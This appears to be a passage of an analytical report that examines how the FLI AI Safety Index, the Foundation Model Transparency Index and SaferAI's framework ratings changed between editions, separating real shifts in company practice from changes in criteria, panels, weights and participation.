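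OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which moved it from 0.01 above the C+ boundary to 0.02 below it. If five people grade a domain and one of them marks OpenAI a full letter lower, its overall score across the six domains drops by about 0.03 (1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6). One reviewer's judgment in one domain could therefore account for the whole change. The institute's report lists the 2.28 as a C in the scorecard but as a C+ in the text.

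The small net change also combines larger changes in opposite directions in individual domains. OpenAI fell from 3.00 to a C+ in Risk Assessment and rose from 1.00 to a D+ in Existential Safety. It still took the lead in Risk Assessment in the same edition, because Anthropic's grade fell further, from 3.18.

Rounding to the nearest letter would remove two of the four downward arrows. It would also change the institute's headline findings that no company scored above a C+ and that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is defensible if each grade is a standard that companies have to meet, but the decimal scores are better for following a trend.

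Seven of the eight companies in both editions had lower numerical scores in July. The average for all eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, which was new, the July average was 1.27, so comparing the averages of all companies in each edition would show a fall of 0.28 instead of 0.16.

### Why xAI fell

xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh came just as the institute added its two new indicators to Current Harms, where xAI got an F. The new indicators explain little of the drop. xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December 2025, with a score of 0.57. Even if it scored zero there in July, that would account for only 0.57 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.10 of the 0.52 it lost overall.

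Leaving out Current Harms gives a matched comparison, since the other five domains have the same 28 indicators in both editions. The December scores are exact to two decimals, but for July the overall scores and letter grades together give only a range. xAI's overall July score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.90. Its F in Current Harms means a score between 0 and 0.69, so the other five add up to between 3.21 and 3.90. Their average is between 0.64 and 0.78, or between 0.63 and 0.79 after allowing for rounding in the overall score.

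| Company | Five-domain average, December 2025 | Five-domain average, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.72 | 2.59 to 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.42 | 2.27 to 2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.07 | 1.95 to 2.02 |
| xAI | 1.30 | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Z.ai | 1.14 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.38 to 1.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.71 |

Without Current Harms, xAI is still fourth in December. In July it drops to fifth, sixth or seventh. Its exact rank is uncertain because its range overlaps with those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its average fell by at least 0.51, about as much as its published score did.

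The letter grades alone would have given a more definite ranking than the evidence supports. Scoring every letter at the bottom of its band puts xAI fifth at 0.54, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34. But Z.ai has three Fs in these five domains, and each F could mean any score from 0 to almost 0.7.

The five-domain averages also show declines that are only partly visible in the published scores. Anthropic's overall score barely moved, but its average on the unchanged indicators fell by at least 0.06. A higher grade in Current Harms, up from C+ to B-, offset most of that loss. OpenAI's and Z.ai's grades rose in that domain too. The institute had added incidents and military work to the domain, and outsiders cannot tell whether the additions helped these companies or held back a larger rise.

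The missing survey is harder to rule out as a cause of xAI's fall. In December 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described in its survey answers who oversees reports, how investigations stay independent and what protections staff have. Without new answers, its governance score fell from 1.20 to an F. Its Information Sharing score, for which returning the survey is an indicator, fell from 2.20 to a D. Those two domains account for 1.4 to 2.4 of the roughly 3.15 points xAI lost across all six domains.

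Part of xAI's loss also came from lower grades in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including a lack of data on AI research and development. DeepSeek returned neither survey and lost even more than xAI, so a company can lose that much without any change in its participation.

Meta, by contrast, returned the July 2026 survey after skipping the previous two, and it was the only company to improve. Its grade rose in four of the five unchanged domains. One of them was Safety Frameworks, where reviewers judge published documents against criteria borrowed from SaferAI, so returning the survey is unlikely to explain all of Meta's gain.

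### How much of the yardstick held still

The Future of Life Institute's description of its indicators as "largely stable" is fair for the last two editions, since it removed none between them, but fits the earlier editions less well. The average score of the six companies that appear in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The first and largest change came when the institute replaced its original 42 indicators with a set of 33.

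The next revision was smaller. Between July 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), the institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. Dropping them breaks the comparison with July on those tests but makes later editions easier to compare. The institute also added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and three indicators on voluntary commitments.

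The institute also moved its lobbying indicator from Governance and Accountability, where it was one of five indicators, to Information Sharing, where it was one of ten. With even weighting, its share of the overall score fell from 3.3% to 1.7%, so a company that lobbied against safety laws could score slightly higher without changing its position.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute cautioned that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and disclosure, norms that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. For December 2025 it added summaries of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets to reduce bias. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also joined the panel. Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, raised its score by 0.50 and DeepSeek by 0.65, while the other five companies gained 0.11 on average.

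The institute said that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risks and that the company had contributed to standards. This modest progress hardly seems enough to raise its score from 0.37 to 1.02, so the new summaries probably helped. The summaries can't be the whole explanation, because they and Zeng were still there in July 2026, when both companies' scores fell again. To separate the effects, the institute would have to re-score the July 2025 evidence using the new sheets.

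Z.ai's grades in Risk Assessment raise the same difficulty, even though it returned both surveys and the domain kept the same six indicators. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute described Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, and gave it 1.50. Seven months later Z.ai got an F, among companies offering "little of substance to assess". In its discussion of the domain, the institute does not explain the drop. Z.ai may have disclosed less about its newer model, or reviewers may have come to expect more.

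For the July 2026 index, the institute also added provisions of state laws in California, New York and Illinois to the sheets. It told reviewers to treat these as context, not as grading thresholds. Even so, reviewers may give companies less credit for a practice once a law requires it.

The panel has changed with every edition. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. The institute describes the July 2026 panel as largely unchanged and mentions that Robert Trager joined, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman also left. If those two had graded a full letter higher than everyone else, Trager included, their departure alone would have lowered the panel average by 0.25, more than the actual average fall of 0.16.

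However, a uniformly stricter panel could not have produced both Meta's gain of 0.22 and DeepSeek's loss of 0.55. The institute could remove much of the doubt by publishing average scores from the six reviewers who served both times, without revealing anyone's individual grades.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights can make grades less consistent across reviewers and domains. It also expects Current Harms grades to understate real harm, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects such as the erosion of users' independent thinking. The rise in several companies' Current Harms grades is therefore weak evidence that their products did less damage.

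### What the index rewards

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Mistral argues that this lets businesses decide how to adapt a model and build in the safety controls they need.

At least one indicator puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage. It covers protections that stop people from removing a model's safety features by training it further, which a developer can do little to prevent once others have the weights. But in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute also gave credit in the index for releasing weights, which it counted as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers worried that releasing them might do more harm than good.

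The indicator on further training cannot explain Mistral's last place. With even weighting, raising Mistral's grade on it from an F to an A+ would add 4.3 ÷ 9 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.08 to its overall score, bringing it to 0.41, which is still the lowest. Even with Anthropic's B- for the whole of Current Harms, Mistral would reach at most about 0.83, behind Alibaba Cloud. Mistral also got Fs for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights.

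Recalculating the scores cannot settle the broader part of Mistral's complaint. If the businesses that deploy an open model are responsible for making it safe, an index of developers covers only part of the system. The institute holds the developer responsible for testing a model's dangerous capabilities before release. Someone who agrees can still think the index should cover more of what happens after release.

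As Axios points out, the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several panel members share its concerns. Such a panel may give lower grades overall than another would, especially in Existential Safety. If the panel's views stay the same, they affect the level of the scores more than the trend.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for returning its survey and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If reviewers weigh the ten indicators evenly, returning the survey can raise a company's overall score by up to 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07. In July 2026, Z.ai, which returned the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

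## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and its new criteria

The transparency index gives its graders less discretion than the AI Safety Index does. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses on its flagship model, and the company's score is the number of yes answers. Every question has the same weight, as the researchers confirmed to a reader of AI Snake Oil, an online newsletter. An outsider can therefore trace the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 to individual questions.

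The indicators belong to three domains. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model. Model indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover how people use the model and the effects of that use.

### Three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 57.93 | 40.69 |
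| Highest and lowest score | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Indicators | original 100 | same 100 | revised 100 |
| Who gathered the evidence | researchers | companies | 7 companies, and researchers for the other 6 |
| Agreement between two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents themselves. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that no developer disclosed much about the effects of its model, such as how many people used it.

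In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators and the standard for earning a point, but asked the companies to write the reports. Information that companies released for the first time in this process added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, which is 7 points above the 2023 average. Some of those 7 points may come from information that was public in 2023 but that the researchers missed.

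All eight companies in both these editions improved, by 19 points on average, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. Roughly half of its 2024 points came from information it had just released. OpenAI gained one point, also with the same model both times, GPT-4.

The 2024 average is an inflated starting point for a trend because it covers only companies that volunteered. The researchers contacted 19 developers and scored the 14 that agreed to write a report. xAI was among the five that did not take part, so it did not affect the average. In 2025 the researchers scored six important companies whether or not they had submitted a report. xAI again submitted none, and its score of 14 points lowered the average.

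### How the questions changed

For the 2025 edition, the researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. To derive the 36, they reworded, split or merged old indicators, and each of these changes affects scores differently.

Rewording a criterion often made it stricter. A company used to earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". The researchers came to think this rewarded useless answers, such as saying that a language model is capable of "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks and behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point. Others listed things their models do well without making clear whether they had trained for them. The researchers also tightened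 the definition of "reproducible", which now requires a company to release the code and prompts it used for an evaluation.

Splitting an indicator gives its topic more weight. One old indicator on data sources was split into two, one on the languages in the training data and one on its subject areas, so a company that discloses neither now misses two points instead of one. Merging has the opposite effect. The old index had separate groups of indicators for risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and the new one combines them into one group of five indicators.

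Many of the new indicators are about topics that mattered less in 2023, such as synthetic training data and the protocols that let AI agents work with other software. Others cover the company itself. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, published an organisation chart of the teams behind their models, and only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build.

Some revisions made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type. They can also earn a point by explaining that they lack certain information, such as how much energy a cloud provider used, and naming the firm that has it.

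The capabilities indicators show how strongly a revision can affect scores. The nine companies scored in both the 2024 and 2025 editions earned 40 of the 45 points available for capabilities in 2024, and 16 of 36 in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral each fell from full marks to one point out of four. Most of this drop probably comes from the new criteria. One of the four indicators requires companies to disclose how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, and no company did so adequately. Another requires reproducible evaluations, which only AI21 Labs and IBM provided. A company that publishes detailed test results but doesn't measure this overlap or release its code and prompts can therefore earn at most half the points.

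### The 17-point fall, step by step

The published company scores add up to 811 for 14 companies in 2024 and 529 for 13 in 2025, which matches the averages of 57.93 and 40.69. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives two scores for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and two for Meta, 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 are consistent with the 2025 average.

The last column of the table comes from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

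| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | researchers |

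Narrowing the comparison to more similar companies changes the size of the fall:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Those seven without IBM and Writer | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |

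Nearly two thirds of the 17.2-point drop in the average score comes from the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and losing them lowers the overall average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowers it by another 8.5. The remaining 6.1 points reflect lower scores among companies that appear in both editions.

Those nine companies lost a net 55 points. Anthropic and Mistral, the two that stopped writing their own reports, account for 42 of the 55. Their lower scores could still reflect less disclosure. Mistral's flagship was Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and Medium 3, whose weights are closed, in 2025. Medium 3 earned no upstream points. But Mistral's missing report, its different model and the new criteria all came at the same time, so the scores alone don't show how much each affected the result.

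The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times hardly changed. Five of the seven scored lower, but gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer nearly offset their losses. The median change was a fall of 6 points, both among these seven and among all nine companies.

In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of those samples. This probably contributed to IBM's gain by helping it avoid losing points for incomplete answers. But IBM still had to release the information, and on six indicators it was the only company to do so.

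None of these comparisons holds the criteria fixed. The seven companies that wrote their own reports lost 16 points on capabilities, more than their net loss of 13 on the whole index. On all other indicators, they earned 54.4% of the available points in 2024 and 54.3% in 2025. These percentages are not a corrected trend, because they exclude the one group of indicators known to have become much harder and include others that became easier. But the revision could clearly have caused a fall as small as 1.9 points per company, and only re-scoring could show whether it did.

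### Effects of the scoring process

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25.0. One reason is that a company can include facts that outsiders can't find. On 59% of the upstream indicators, 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point.

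Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* checks this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a model's weights or terms of use. The researchers should have been able to find these without help. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. This suggests that secretiveness explains part of the 29-point gap, but the test is too small to show how much, especially because every company earned two of the six points.

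Companies also affect their scores by responding to the researchers' first assessment. In 2025 they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The 9.71 average cannot cover all 13 companies, because no whole number of points divided by 13 gives that figure. It matches a total of 68 points across seven companies, probably the seven that had submitted reports. Whichever companies it covers, the average gain is larger than the 6.1-point fall among the nine companies in both editions. A company that assigned fewer staff to responding than it had in 2024 could easily have lost several points without otherwise becoming more secretive.

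Disagreement between scorers matters less. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, then discussed the cases where they differed (206 in 2024 and 138 in 2025). If they had settled each case by tossing a coin, the change in a single company's score would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and the change in the seven-company average by about 1. Errors of this size could explain Amazon's 2-point fall but not Meta's 29-point one. The real errors are probably smaller, since the researchers discussed the evidence. However, high agreement within each edition cannot show that scorers were equally strict in both, because two people can become stricter together.

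### What companies stopped disclosing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges most of these problems. The body of the paper lists differences in indicators, companies, ways of reporting and flagship models as possible contributors to the fall, then compares only the companies that appear in both editions. Anthropic wrote no report but worked closely with the researchers, so they say they cannot tell whether the company put in more or less effort than in 2024.

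For their most controlled comparison, they hold both the companies and the indicators fixed and compare the disclosures themselves. This turns up several clear cases of companies withholding what they used to publish:

| Company | Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) | not disclosed |
| OpenAI | provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | not disclosed |
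| Meta | training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |

AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. In 2024, OpenAI explained how it combined automated systems with human reviewers to catch misuse, and how it warned or banned users. It disclosed much less about enforcement in its documentation for o3, the model scored in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

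These cases are better evidence of declining transparency than the fall in the average, because a reader can compare the two disclosures directly. They don't show how common the decline was, because the researchers chose them as examples. They also cover more topics than the nine unchanged indicators. The paper gives no average score for those nine alone, but outsiders could calculate one from the indicator-level scores in Stanford CRFM's public repository. With only nine indicators, a single answer would shift a company's result by 11 percentage points.

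The indicators on computing power, which the researchers describe as largely the same as before, allow a larger but less exact comparison. In 2024, the five companies that wrote their own reports both times and whose total scores fell earned 13 of the 35 points available for computing power. In 2025, with two more indicators per company, they earned 6 of 45. Adding indicators cannot reduce the number of points a company earns, so either these companies disclosed less or the older indicators became stricter. The documented cases point to less disclosure, at least at AI21 Labs, which went from six points to two, and Meta, which went from five to two. Amazon gained a point over the same period.

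Companies made progress on other topics. Eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, and the index's request prompted some of them to do so for the first time. An earlier study cited in the paper found no public information on this from 11 of 16 companies that had pledged to protect their weights.

The paper's abstract is less cautious than its analysis. It mentions the new indicators and companies but reports that progress on transparency "has deteriorated," citing the two averages, 58 and 40, as evidence. Stanford University's news item cautions readers about the change in criteria and notes that all four newcomers finished in the bottom half. Yet it cites Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 as an example of a company becoming less transparent, without explaining that Mistral wrote its own report only in 2024. Neither text gives the average for the nine companies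 in both editions. The Stanford CRFM project page, which says "Companies score worse this year," is closer to what the scores can support.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also describes the 2025 average as a return to the 2023 level. The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 35.8, then 53.8, then 43.0, so by 2025 they had lost more than half of their earlier gain, but not all of it. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

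### An AI agent as evidence gatherer

For the six companies that submitted no report in 2025, the researchers also tested whether an AI agent they built on Anthropic's Claude 4 could find the evidence. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches on the company's own sites and read the PDFs it found. It then returned a yes or no with its evidence and reasons. The researchers searched independently and compared the results, but they did not use any of the agent's scores.

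The table gives the average number of indicators per company on which one search found more relevant information than the other:

| Domain | Researchers found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The agent found more than the researchers did for five of the six companies and tied with them on Alibaba. It did best on downstream indicators, where a company's policies may be spread over many web pages. The researchers did better on upstream indicators, which they think depend more on reading a few technical documents closely. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to check everything it found.

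The researchers combined both sets of evidence in the final reports, so the search for the 2025 edition was more thorough than a human team would have managed alone. This affects comparisons with 2023, when the researchers also gathered the evidence but had no agent. Anthropic scored 36 that year and 46 in 2025. The agent found extra information about Anthropic on 13 indicators, and if most of it earned points, the better search could account for the whole increase. Without the agent, the six companies would probably have scored lower in 2025, and the overall average would have fallen by more than 17 points from 2024.

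Newer models would probably find still more. If a publisher upgrades its agent between editions, scores may rise because the search has improved, unless the publisher also runs the new agent on the earlier edition's documents.

As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is still the latest. The researchers expect the next one to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. They designed the 2025 data indicators to match the EU's template for that summary. If the next edition keeps those indicators, companies could gain points on them just by complying with the law.

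## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI rates companies on what they promise in writing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers agreed to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve companies that had done so, using criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 34%.

### How a framework gets its score

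The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What the raters look for |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | coverage of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and accounts of how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | a stated limit on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds that trigger safeguards |
| Risk treatment | security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and continued testing |
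| Risk governance | who decides, who can object, audits, board oversight, staff culture and openness |

SaferAI scores each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps gets 50%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

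The criteria within a dimension have different weights. In risk identification, classifying known risks counts for 40%, searching for unknown ones for 20%, and modelling how risks could cause harm for 40%. OpenAI scored 63, 0 and 18 on these criteria, so its score for the dimension is 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 32.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed their work. SaferAI publishes its reasons for each score with quotations from the framework, so outsiders can check individual judgements, which they can't do with the AI Safety Index. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

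The ratings cover whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to flag any model. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell in 2025

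In its first edition, in October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. SaferAI's post introducing the system, *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, reserved "strong" for grades above 4. Chow (2024) reported in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* that Anthropic came first with 2.2. The second edition, in July 2025, covered twelve companies and used percentages. The paper's scores come from a later round, which included frameworks that companies had revised since July.

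| | October 2024 | July 2025 | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | all public documents | frameworks only | frameworks only |
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "very weak" (14%) | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in the first edition, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. If Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 converts directly to 44%, it fell by 9 percentage points. But SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and system cards (the reports that companies publish with their models). If the criteria are unchanged, removing evidence can lower a company's score but never raise it, and companies that publish a lot could lose the most points.

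Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason for the change. Counting everything a company publishes could favour large companies that publish more, and a research paper may describe something the company tried once and then dropped. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 paper. Its current framework doesn't promise such testing, so Anthropic now scores 0% for the search for unknown risks.

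Google DeepMind's fall fits the same explanation. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that the company scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. Google DeepMind could therefore have dropped without doing any less for safety. SaferAI also told TIME that its method had become more detailed, which accounted for some of the differences.

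At least part of the fall in Anthropic's rating reflects a real change in its commitments. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 documents again under the 2025 rules to find out how much this lowered Anthropic's rating.

The gains at xAI and Meta are harder to attribute to the narrower evidence, because both companies published frameworks in February 2025, after the first edition. The gains show that both had put more in writing, though the size of the gains still depends on the new criteria.

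### What a one-point lead depends on

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
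| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Across these companies, the squared correlation between a dimension's score and the overall score ranges from 0.60 for analysis to 0.79 for treatment. The dimensions' equal weights therefore give them fairly equal influence, unlike the weights in the university rankings that Paruolo and colleagues examined.

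Small changes to the weights can still reverse close results. OpenAI beats Anthropic on two dimensions, and Anthropic's lead depends mostly on governance. Suppose governance has weight w and the other three dimensions share the rest equally:

Anthropic = 49w + 29.33(1 − w)

OpenAI = 35w + 32.67(1 − w)

The two are equal when 14w = 3.33(1 − w), which gives w = 0.19. Lowering the weight of governance from 25% to below about 19% therefore puts OpenAI first. The same calculation for each dimension, and for Meta and Google DeepMind, gives these reversal points:

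| Dimension | OpenAI passes Anthropic | Google DeepMind passes Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | above 36% | never |
| Analysis | above 34% | below 10% |
| Treatment | never | above 34% |
| Governance | below 19% | never |

A publisher who thought safeguards mattered somewhat more than documenting risk could reasonably give treatment 35% of the weight, which would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The lead that the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have over the rest is much less sensitive to the weights. G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance had more than about 81% of the weight, and Meta would pass Anthropic only if analysis had more than about 76%.

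A single criterion can matter as much as a whole dimension. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it will retest its models, and OpenAI scored 0%. This criterion has 1.25% of the total weight, so it gives Anthropic a 1.25-point advantage, which is more than its entire lead.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller than the table shows, because one of the paper's subtotals doesn't match its component scores and weights. On thresholds for rising risk, Meta scored 50, 0 and 25, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 25%, but the paper lists 33%. Recalculating both companies' totals from the individual criteria gives Meta 20.8 and Google DeepMind 20.4. The order then reverses once treatment has about 29% of the weight instead of 34%.

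The paper also gives two figures, 51% and 54%, for what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. The 51% figure uses 28% for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's score for the whole dimension. Taking the best score on each criterion instead gives 39% for risk analysis and 54% overall. This weakens the paper's suggestion that companies have little to learn from one another about risk analysis, because the median company scores 22 points below the best available practice, not 11.

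### The same documents scored twice

Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time, but judgements can still change when the criteria don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) and *Risk Identification* (2025), two grading sheets from its July 2025 index, reproduce some of SaferAI's scores from that month. Those scores and Stelling and colleagues' paper rate the same versions of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and Anthropic's (May 2025), so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the raters.

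| | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, paper | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | 30% | 38% | 30% | 63% |
| Risk identification as a whole | 28% | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 48% | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| Overall | 35% | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The overall scores hardly changed because the changes largely cancelled out, but some component scores changed a lot. OpenAI's score for classifying known risks more than doubled without any change to its framework, a difference equivalent to about 3 points in the overall score. A change of a point or two in an overall score between editions, or a larger change on a single criterion, is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed.

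### Frameworks that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could apply the same criteria to the old and new versions. They found several commitments that had become weaker or vaguer:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | a commitment | the company may show outside testers unredacted publications |
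| xAI, telling law enforcement | immediately | the company may do so |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | will be updated | may be updated if necessary |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | measured against 2020–2024 rates, with doubling as an example | measured against "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | three named councils | an "appropriate governance function" |

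A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The new version of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

This is better evidence of a trend than the falls between October 2024 and July 2025, when the evidence, the scale and the level of detail in the criteria all changed. Here the companies, the type of document and the criteria stay the same, and readers can compare the two wordings without relying on the scores. These were also the only two companies that revised their frameworks during the analysis, so the researchers didn't pick them for their bad results.

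The scores require more careful interpretation than the wording. xAI's score for escalation procedures fell from 75% in July 2025 to 50%, which the paper attributes to the revision. But Anthropic and OpenAI also lost 25 points on that criterion, though their documents hadn't changed, so the raters had probably become stricter. The drop in Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge to management, from 28% to 14%, is more convincing because Anthropic's score rose from 35% to 39% and OpenAI's fell only from 53% to 48%.

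The evidence also doesn't show that Google DeepMind's framework became worse overall. The company extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation, and its total score stayed at 20%. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may tighten its internal procedures while publishing less detail about them. Neither company explained the changes the researchers identified, so outsiders cannot tell whether each company lowered its standards or found that the old wording didn't work.

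Anthropic did explain a larger change. The company had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. In version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the overall risk depends on every leading developer and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

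The paper's scores don't reflect this change. They are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026, and version 3.3 followed in May (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which has 3.25% of the total weight. If the new policy scored zero there and the same everywhere else, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points and fall behind OpenAI. But it could gain points elsewhere, since version 3.2 gave an outside oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports.

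Google DeepMind and Meta also published new versions in April 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July, according to the Future of Life Institute. The paper's table therefore records what companies promised in 2025 and is not a current ranking.

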